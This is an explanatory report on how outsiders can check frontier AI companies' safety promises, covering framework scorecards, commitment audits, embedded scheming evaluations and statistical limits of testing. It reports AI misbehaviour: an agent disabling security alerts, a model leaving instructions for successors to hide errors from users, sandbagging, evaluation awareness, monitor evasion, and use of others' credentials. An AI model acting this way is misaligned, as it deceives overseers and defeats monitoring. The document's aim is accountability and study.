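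A company could fully keep this promise and still release a dangerous model. It might have picked 120 because its next model was likely to score 110. The questions might test knowledge that a weapon-maker could easily find elsewhere, or the company might have trained the model in a way that lowered its score. Once outsiders can see the test, they can dispute the company's choice of it, which they couldn't do with the vague sentence.

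### Twelve policies against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored how much companies commit to in their published policies. They covered the same twelve companies as METR. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which has published ratings of AI companies' risk management since 2024.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had proposed grading policies from A to F on seven broad criteria. Stelling and colleagues wanted more specific criteria. They took their 65 from a 2025 framework, which three of them had helped write, that adapts risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. They call this an aspirational benchmark because those industries have had decades to develop their practices.

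Each criterion has a checklist. One checklist, for example, covers whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A policy gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% as the detail improves, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Writing "we will" gets a higher score than writing "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four groups of criteria, another did the fourth, and two more then reviewed everything for consistency. The researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a company or a critic can contest any of them.

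The four groups count equally, so Anthropic's 34% is simply the average of its four group scores.

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
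| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

For the last row, the researchers took the best score any company achieved on each criterion and combined these scores with the usual weights. A company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying every leading practice its competitors have already put in writing. But for 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

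The policies are strongest on who approves development and release, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for these procedures. They are much weaker on measurement. Eight scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, and seven scored that low for testing frequency. No company scored above 50% for its commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short. xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

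No company scored above 10% for numerical limits on how often its misuse safeguards may fail. This is hard to reconcile with xAI's failure limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions, and it shows how much a score depends on how the researchers interpret a passage. They acknowledge that reasonable people could score some passages differently. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third.

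A bigger limitation is that all of these scores assess companies' documents rather than their conduct. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card. The scores also measure whether a process exists on paper, not its quality, so a company can earn marks for a clear threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

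### When silence looks like a broken promise

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple signed them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses what the companies had done to fulfil them, using 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt from the commitments. It uses only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, leaving out journalism and leaks.

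Two researchers independently gave a yes-or-no score to each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, so the companies may well have read their promises differently too.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time took the top six places. The weakest areas were rewards for outside reports of flaws, at 34%, and the security of model weights. The paper's average for model weight security is 17% in the abstract but 23% in the results, because Palantir is among eleven companies with a score of zero in the text but has full marks in the table.

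A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have kept the promise without publishing anything about it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof, and they have the best reason to stay silent about security. But they can still disclose some security measures. Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme against insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described how they control access to weights.

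Some errors also favoured the companies. The highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies received credit because they made no such models. The other half averaged 84%. So part of the gap between the scores for labelling and weight security comes from the scoring method. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. "Protect children" was too vague for the researchers to weigh one fact against the other.

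Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report, perhaps after six months, what they did about each commitment. They praise a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Anthropic is reporting on itself there, but a critic can look up each claim and dispute it.

### How promises change between versions

Outsiders checking a promise also need to know its history. Anthropic keeps a page with all versions of its policy, dated summaries of the changes and, for most revisions, a copy with the edits marked. Some entries record small failures. In October 2024, the company reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. In the same revision, it lengthened the interval between tests to six months. The delay was trivial, but it was identifiable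 as a breach because the policy set a specific deadline.

Other companies leave readers to find policy changes themselves. Stelling and colleagues compared versions of two policies and found weaker wording that the companies hadn't explained, though they may have had good reasons for it. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, but by August it wrote that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. It later changed this to acceleration "from historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function".

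A log does not settle every dispute over whether a company kept a commitment. In September 2023 Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the same day that Anthropic's current policy did not publicly define ASL-4, and accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises.

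A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated. Under a revision in October 2024, the spokesperson said, the levels now stood for increasingly strict safeguards, and Anthropic no longer had to define the next level in advance. After the article appeared, the company added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this, but replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the policy lacked. Obsolete also clarified that Anthropic's main history page didn't flag the removal of the promise, but a redline linked from that page discussed it.

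A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* also asked whether Anthropic had "reached" ASL-3 at all, since it had applied ASL-3 as a precaution and had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold.

Both sides had a case because the 2023 promise did not make clear what would trigger it or what action it required. If using ASL-3 protections counts as reaching ASL-3, Anthropic had done only part of what it originally promised. The policy in force at the release instead required Anthropic to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic announced this new duty in its public summary of March 2025 but did not mention the promise to define the next level, so readers had to find out what had happened to that promise from a separate PDF.

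Anthropic objected to the suggestion that it could change its policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process makes changes slower and more deliberate, but it gives the public no say. In the same month as the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. Readers could at least find the change and disagree with it, because the company had logged it.

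### The case for flexible wording

Anthropic's first year with its policy shows why a company might want looser promises. It had committed to a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, then found that it could not confidently predict the effects of such an increase with its techniques. It also ran some tests three days late, but said the tests were better because staff had used the time to improve them. A company that must follow its old text exactly may have to run a worse test on schedule. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better process for tracking its compliance.

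Outsiders can hardly hold a company to wording that leaves every decision to its leaders. Competitors can't rely on such a promise either when they decide whether to keep their own safeguards. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between using a policy to help a company learn how to manage risk and using it to let regulators and the public hold the company to account. Flexible wording may suit the first use but serves the second badly, and they judge that current policies fit the first better. California's law lets the state penalise a large developer for violating its own policy, which should encourage companies to keep their promises but also gives them a reason to promise less.

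Immature science is a strong argument for keeping some parts of a commitment flexible, but a weak one for others. Nobody yet knows the best test for dangerous biological ability, so a company should be free to replace its test. But it can already state who decides, when it will publish, and who can grant an exception. The scores fit this distinction, since a company that combined the best practices would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance practices that already exist, while the methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet.

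A company can therefore remain free to change its tests while committing to a fixed procedure. For example, it could promise to publish the reason for any new test, with results from both the old and the new one, before it decides on a release. Outside readers can also help improve a commitment's wording. After Anthropic published version 3.0, readers noticed that one threshold, for AI that compresses two years of progress into one, could refer to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified five weeks later that it meant capabilities.

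Version 3.0 also shows that a promise can become easier to check by requiring less of the company. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic commits to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices once the models reach its threshold for high-stakes sabotage. Outsiders can easily see whether Anthropic has published that description, but publishing it is far less demanding than the pause Anthropic had previously promised.

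## The evidence an outsider needs and what companies publish

An outsider can check a precise promise, such as one that a tester will spend 300 hours attacking a model's safeguards, but usually needs records that the company holds. A company can publish hundreds of pages about a model and still omit those records, so it helps to start from a claim and identify the evidence that would support or refute it.

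A claim has to be specific enough to check against records. "Our models behave as intended" is too broad for that. A more useful claim would be "between May and August, no agent running on this model tried to switch off its monitoring during internal coding work". It names the model, the period, the behaviour and the setting, so a single log entry could be enough to disprove it.

### Six questions to ask a company

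| Question | Evidence for a reassuring answer | Evidence against it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Skilled testers fail at dangerous tasks despite good tools, many attempts and a version that does not refuse | One credible success | Testers to whom the company gives such a version; the public can try only the released one |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Experts attack them at length and get nothing harmful | A working jailbreak, or misuse that the filters missed | Testers and users; only the company has the full misuse records |
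| Does the model behave as intended? | Few violations in realistic tests and in monitored work | Records of deception, or of training that rewarded it | Testers in part; the company holds the training and usage records |
| How does the company use it internally? | Logs in which monitoring covers every agent and staff follow up the alerts | An unmonitored agent with broad permissions | Staff, and any outsiders the company admits |
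| How well does the company secure it? | Hired attackers fail to reach the weights | A theft, or access for staff who do not need it | The company and its security testers |
| How does the company handle incidents? | Dated records, from detection to repair, that match the accounts of those affected | A serious incident that the company knew about and left out | The company; affected organisations see their own part |

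Refuting a claim often takes less evidence than establishing it. For example, if a model succeeds once at a dangerous task, the claim that it can't do the task is false, but even a thousand failures only make that claim more plausible.

The questions about capabilities and safeguards are the easiest for outsiders to answer, since anyone can attack a released model. Outsiders have much less evidence about how companies use models internally. For example, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. Nobody could have discovered this by testing the public version of the model.

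A company can also measure the wrong thing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives an example from Anthropic's advice on designing safety tests. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail to direct a person in crisis to help. Anthropic recommends measuring whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and counting refusals of harmless requests as well as answers to harmful ones.

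### From an assertion to direct observation

Evidence on any of the six questions can be weak or strong. The table starts with the weakest kind.

| Kind of evidence | What an outsider can do with it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Hold the company to it later | The company may have no evidence at all |
| Summary result | Compare it with earlier models or competitors | The company chose the test, the model version and the figure |
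| Method and full result | Criticise the test and check the calculation | The company may have scored runs wrongly or left some out |
| Raw records | Score the runs again and find behaviour that nobody counted | Records may be missing, or too numerous to read |
| Independent replication | Learn whether another tester gets the same result | Both testers may share a mistaken assumption |
| Direct observation of practice | Compare what staff do with what the policy requires | The company may choose what the observer sees |

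*Scheming research* lists work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Its entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a typical summary of results, covering what Apollo tested (strategic deception, scheming and sabotage), the models it used for comparison and its key findings. This is useful to readers who trust Apollo, but anyone who doubts a finding needs to see the method.

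Anthropic warns that test results may depend on details of the method, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even how the answer options are arranged. It advises developers to report statistical uncertainty, check AI graders against human experts and record the settings so that others can repeat the tests.

Raw records are especially important for agents. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators must examine everything an agent did during a task, because it may have reached the right result by a shortcut. Anthropic discovered its three intrusions by going back through old test records. Two of the affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. That commentary recommends that every evaluation leave a "receipt" of the version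 and configuration that ran, so that a tester who discovers a faulty setup months later can work out which results it affected.

Independent replication is rarer. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results (OpenAI, 2025). But the exercise covered only publicly released models, so it could provide little evidence about how either company trains its models or uses them internally.

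The order in the table is a rule of thumb. A second team that repeats a biology test will learn more about a model's knowledge than an observer who spends a month in the company's offices. But the observer is more useful for finding out whether anyone responds to a security alert at night.

### Apollo's four claims about subversion

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) applies the claim-based approach to scheming, in which an AI model covertly subverts its developer to pursue unintended goals. The paper proposes that evaluators working inside a company try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and publish the results. Apollo borrowed many of the principles from auditing in other high-stakes industries and regards them as a minimal starting point.

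OpenAI has since agreed to a pilot in which Apollo will assess four claims. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them from OpenAI's announcement:

- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

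To assess the claim about training, Apollo needs to know what the company rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. If a model scores better by hiding an error than by admitting it, training encourages concealment, even if nobody intended it. Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, and training results with the rewards and any available reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. It will also be able to query checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training.

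OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors from the user. The finding does not establish whether training rewarded this behaviour. To find out, an assessor would need records that allow them to compare the scores of runs with and without such instructions, and to check whether the instructions became more common as training continued.

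A clear case of subversion in a test would refute the claim about evaluations and red teaming, but researchers disagree about what counts as one. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It criticizes the field for relying on anecdotes and for lacking controls, such as a matching task in which the model has no reason to deceive anyone. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the company had been very open that its well-known result on blackmail by a model came from stress-testing and did not represent normal use. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, also quoted there, felt that the critics had lumped his group's work in with weaker studies. Outsiders need the full method and the transcripts to judge such disputes, whether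 the published result makes the model look dangerous or safe.

The claim about internal use is a statement about the past, so one record of an attempt would refute it. To support it, Apollo would need to know that the logs cover all the relevant use, and to examine some runs that the monitors did not flag. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that when safeguards block an action, staff can learn less about how the model would have acted without them.

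The value of those logs depends on the last claim, about detectability. If models made five independent attempts at subversion and monitors catch half of all attempts, the chance that all five go unnoticed is about 3%. If monitors catch only one in ten, the chance is 59%, and a clean record is weak evidence that no attempts were made. An assessor can estimate the detection rate by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the monitors catch, though real attempts may look different from planted ones. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitors in some tests, which suggests that detection may become harder.

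All four claims could be true of a model that still causes harm. For instance, the agent that disabled the security alerts seems to have misunderstood an instruction, which does not count as covert subversion. The claims also don't cover criminals who misuse a model or spies who steal it. Apollo can examine only the agreed claims, models and periods, so its conclusions will have the same limits. A reader should therefore check which questions the company and the evaluator left out, as well as the answers to the ones they chose.

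### Why a clean test can mislead

**Testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability.** A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers wrote a poor prompt, supplied the wrong tools or used a version that refuses such requests. They may also have made too few attempts. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts will usually fail a single attempt, but will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. A patient attacker can keep trying, so a company that claims its model lacks an ability should publish how hard its testers tried. Thorough testing can be expensive. Chen and colleagues report that running several agents on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits.

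**A model may recognise the test.** This is called evaluation awareness, and it can affect tests of both ability and behaviour. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that underperform on capability tests (sandbagging) and models that present themselves as safer or more cooperative than they are. OpenAI and Apollo faced this problem in 2025 when they developed a method to reduce scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions by its o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the model may have behaved better partly because it recognised the test, so the true improvement could be smaller.

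Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. In a more recent study, OpenAI examined models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Such a test can therefore help rank models even if the failure rates it measures are wrong.

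Testers can respond with more realistic tests. OpenAI takes de-identified conversations from real use and has different models continue them, with another model simulating the responses of any tools. Inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal that the situation is artificial, and newer models are better at noticing them. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, known as white-box access. With it, they can look for awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning, or alter the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes.

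**A sample can miss rare failures.** Suppose a tester runs 300 trials and sees no failures. If each trial has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore just under 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick approximation.) If the model completes 100,000 runs a day, a failure rate at the bound would produce about 1,000 daily failures.

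The true failure rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate as high as 1,000 failures a day with 95% confidence. A much lower rate could also be a problem. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs would have about a 74% chance of getting through all 300 trials without a failure, and would then fail about 100 times a day. To reduce the upper bound to one failure a day, the tester would need around 300,000 trials without a failure.

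The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent. If the tester runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and every repeat of a scenario turns out the same way, there are really only 30 results. The bound rises to about 9.5%.
- The trials are as likely to fail as runs in real use. This assumption breaks down if the model behaves differently in tests, or if users deliberately search for its weaknesses.
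- The tester notices every failure. If the tester catches only half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%.
- The tester fixed the number of trials in advance and reports all of them.
- The model, its tools and its safeguards stay the same after the test.

Anthropic's review of its 141,000 test runs shows how rare serious failures can be. If each of the three incidents it found had occurred in a single run, a random sample of 300 runs would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. The incidents were also not independent, because they clustered around faulty test environments. The bound also does not account for severity, which matters because a thousand clumsy refusals a day might be tolerable when even one successful theft of the weights would not be.

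This is part of why Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), doubts that results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. For the rarest failures, a targeted search can be more useful than a larger random sample. OpenAI's auditing agents, for example, have found models that used other people's credentials and that invented replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible but can't measure how often it will happen in ordinary use.

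### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 covers several kinds of alignment test, as well as the capability ratings and safeguards. According to OpenAI, these tests measure whether agents get around restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive or unauthorised actions, carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, or break the company's rules for model behaviour.

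These tests mostly target problems that OpenAI already knows about. The company is still working to extend them to realistic research work, longer interactions and different software around the model. A system card does not come with complete records of the test runs, so outsiders can't rescore them.

The results may also depend on which version the testers had. In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. When Apollo later compared that version with the released one, the scheming rate had halved in tests that gave the model no goal, but had not changed significantly in tests that pushed it strongly towards one. Apollo was still unsure whether its advice had been adequate or too cautious. A card should therefore specify which version each result describes and what changed before release.

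A risk report can cover things that a system card leaves out. Anthropic introduced regular risk reports with version 3.0 of its policy to describe the risks from all its models and how it manages them. Because their timing does not depend on a release, these reports can discuss models that Anthropic uses only internally. They can also explain how monitoring, security and staff procedures work together. But the public has few ways to check an account of internal practice. If Anthropic writes that it monitors a certain group of agents, ordinary readers have no logs to check this against. However, METR has reviewed some of these reports using non-public information.

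A safety case sets out the argument that connects the evidence to a conclusion. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. Apollo Research compares such safety cases to those that developers of nuclear power plants and aircraft make before they put their systems into use.

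Suppose a company argues that it can safely train a model because its monitors caught 98 of 100 planted sabotage attempts and real attempts would look much the same. A critic can accept the test result and still reject the assumption about real attempts. If the company published only a list of scores, the critic might not know that its conclusion depended on this assumption.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training, which system cards usually describe only after it has finished. The company plans to make its agents' searches for misbehaviour a core source of evidence for its safety cases, and to share more of the results as the work matures. For now, outsiders lack much of the evidence they would need to judge such a case. Unless someone outside OpenAI can reject a safety case, the company both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

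### Risks before the model is finished

Until recently, external evaluators often received a model only shortly before its release. They tested the final checkpoint, which is the version that the company intended to publish. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is insufficient:

- Some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment, long before a release. For example, a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor.
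- Many risks depend on the controls around a model as much as on the model. These include whether monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to warnings.
- The final model may recognise that it is in a test.

Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face attack. It involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released, so a test of the finished version would have come too late. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also argues that risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. It recommends that outsiders start by assessing the monitoring, security controls and permissions for internal agents, and the alignment of the models.

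Apollo Research also proposes "training-run assessments", which would examine intermediate checkpoints, training tasks, rewards, datasets and the developer's response to warning signs. These records can reveal behaviour that later training removed or made harder to notice. If a model lied often halfway through training but never in the final tests, the developer may have fixed the problem, or may have taught the model to lie only when it is unlikely to be caught. An assessor who has only the final tests can't tell which happened, and wouldn't know that the model had lied earlier.

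Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading companies that they need them. The case for examining training is still strong, because it rests on incidents that have already happened. But it doesn't require outsiders to do all of the work. The Frontier Model Forum argues that third-party assessment can complement internal safety processes but not replace them, since a company's own staff have deep knowledge of its systems. Apollo's proposal would also allow a developer to do the analysis and an outsider to then verify the resulting claims. Tests of the finished model remain necessary too, because millions of people will use that version and some will try to misuse it.

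### Access is not evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a response by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, to the companies' promises of deeper access. It discusses how to make the results of such access useful. An evaluator with a desk, a login and millions of log entries may still be unable to support or refute any particular claim. To produce evidence, the evaluator also needs a clear question, the right records, a reliable way to analyse them and enough time to do so. The public then needs to learn what the evaluator found.

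The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be for outsiders to analyse the evidence. The researchers from METR and Redwood had two days on site at first, and six in total. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged were much less reliable than human researchers and had much worse judgement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt, who took part, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigation still gave the public an outside account of the incident, but its reliability depended on the quality of the analysis as well as the amount of access. Readers could take the agents' weaknesses into account because the researchers disclosed them.

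More than 100 researchers and other signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the broader terms of the evaluation. Without this information, readers can't tell whether "we found no evidence of sabotage" is based on a three-month search of every log or on a slide deck.

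### What should stay secret

Companies have reason to withhold dangerous details and trade secrets. Evaluators may also need to hide their test questions from the developer, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out. If the questions leak into the training data, which full publication can cause, a model can score well because it has seen them before, and later results will be less informative.

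Disclosure lets people outside the company find mistakes. For example, critics could not have objected to missing controls in scheming research if the researchers had published only their conclusions. Secrecy also lets a company publish only its best results, and outsiders may mistake a weak test for a strong one because they can't see what it involved. And it keeps other developers from learning from the company's methods.

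These arguments apply to different kinds of information. A company can keep 200 questions about biological weapons secret and still publish how many there were, who wrote them, how it scored the answers, which version of the model it tested and how often it ran the test. None of these details would help someone make a weapon. The company could also give the questions to an outside evaluator, who could repeat the test and publish the score. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes technical safeguards that could let evaluators examine a model's internals remotely while protecting both sides' information.

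Some evidence will remain difficult to share. For example, an evaluator might find that a training method rewards deception but be unable to explain why without revealing the method. The evaluator can then publish the conclusion, say what kind of evidence is withheld, and explain how much the conclusion depends on it. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator about that evidence, which is reasonable only if the company could not influence the finding.

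## Scorecards that compare companies

A scorecard turns published evidence into grades, which lets people who don't read system cards see how companies compare. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute hopes the grades will put companies' reputations at stake and so offset the commercial pressure to neglect safety. In the earlier example of two companies, each would then gain less by dropping a safeguard while the other kept it.

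### How the institute arrives at a grade

Its staff first choose what to measure. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from whether a company tests for dangerous abilities to whether it publishes its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model). The staff also chose nine companies, mostly by the strength of their models, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The choice of indicators may matter more than any later decision, because a practice that is not on the list is unlikely to affect a grade. For example, investment in protecting model weights is not on the list because companies rarely disclose it.

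The staff then collected policies, system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The staff had to decide which news reports were credible, and they took official statements as true because they could not check them. They stopped collecting on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face attack in July or anything companies disclosed later.

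Seven volunteer reviewers from universities and nonprofits read this evidence and graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. They graded against an absolute standard rather than on a curve, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. One reviewer could therefore treat the lack of an independent audit as decisive while another barely counted it. Reviewers may also set the bar so high that nobody can currently prove they meet it. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes one of them, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, as wanting proof that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is no more than one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors.

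The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains. This gives the four indicators on existential safety together as much influence as the ten on information sharing. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, each existential safety indicator would make up about 4.2% of the overall score, and each information sharing indicator about 1.7%.

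### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Overall (score) | December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
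| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute's text contradicts the table in two places. It gives OpenAI a C+, but OpenAI scored below the 2.3 needed for that grade, so the table's C is right. It also gives the highest grade for existential safety as C-, but no company got above a D+.

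Existential safety means preparedness for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. It is the weakest domain for each of the top four companies, and the other five all failed it and at least one other domain. Reviewers found that even the three leaders lacked an explicit strategy, though they did better than the rest because they had published relevant research and supported outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying mainly on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because detecting a problem does not prevent it. Another thought alignment was inadequate as the main strategy, since some of the worst harms so far arguably came from models that were too accommodating to their users. Reviewers with different views on which research is promising might have graded this domain differently.

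Other findings are easier to check. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people cause harm. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests related to internal deployment, and it reported that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. That disclosure counts against OpenAI's practice, but reviewers could not criticise the other companies on this point because those companies disclosed nothing about it.

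An average can hide a serious concern. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's weakened pause pledge for undermining safety frameworks across the industry, but Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) notes that the reviewers also criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. Anthropic ranked first of the nine companies, but its grade of C+ does not show that it is safe.

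### What changed since December

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers noted that Meta had run more evaluations and published a fuller framework. They criticised xAI for gaps in its testing and for reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexualised images of minors.

The institute kept 35 indicators from the December edition, which makes the editions easier to compare. It added two to the current harms domain, one on companies' responses to major incidents and one on military use. It also added Mistral to the companies graded and Robert Trager of Oxford to the panel. Five companies answered the survey in each edition, but xAI, which answered last time, did not answer this time. Some of the fall in xAI's grades may therefore come from the new indicators or from not answering the survey, but the published grades do not show how much each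 contributed.

A change of letter can also depend on a small difference in score. OpenAI went from C+ to C with a score 0.02 below the boundary. In a domain graded by five reviewers, a B instead of a C from one of them would have raised its overall score by 0.03, enough to keep its C+.

### Changing the weights

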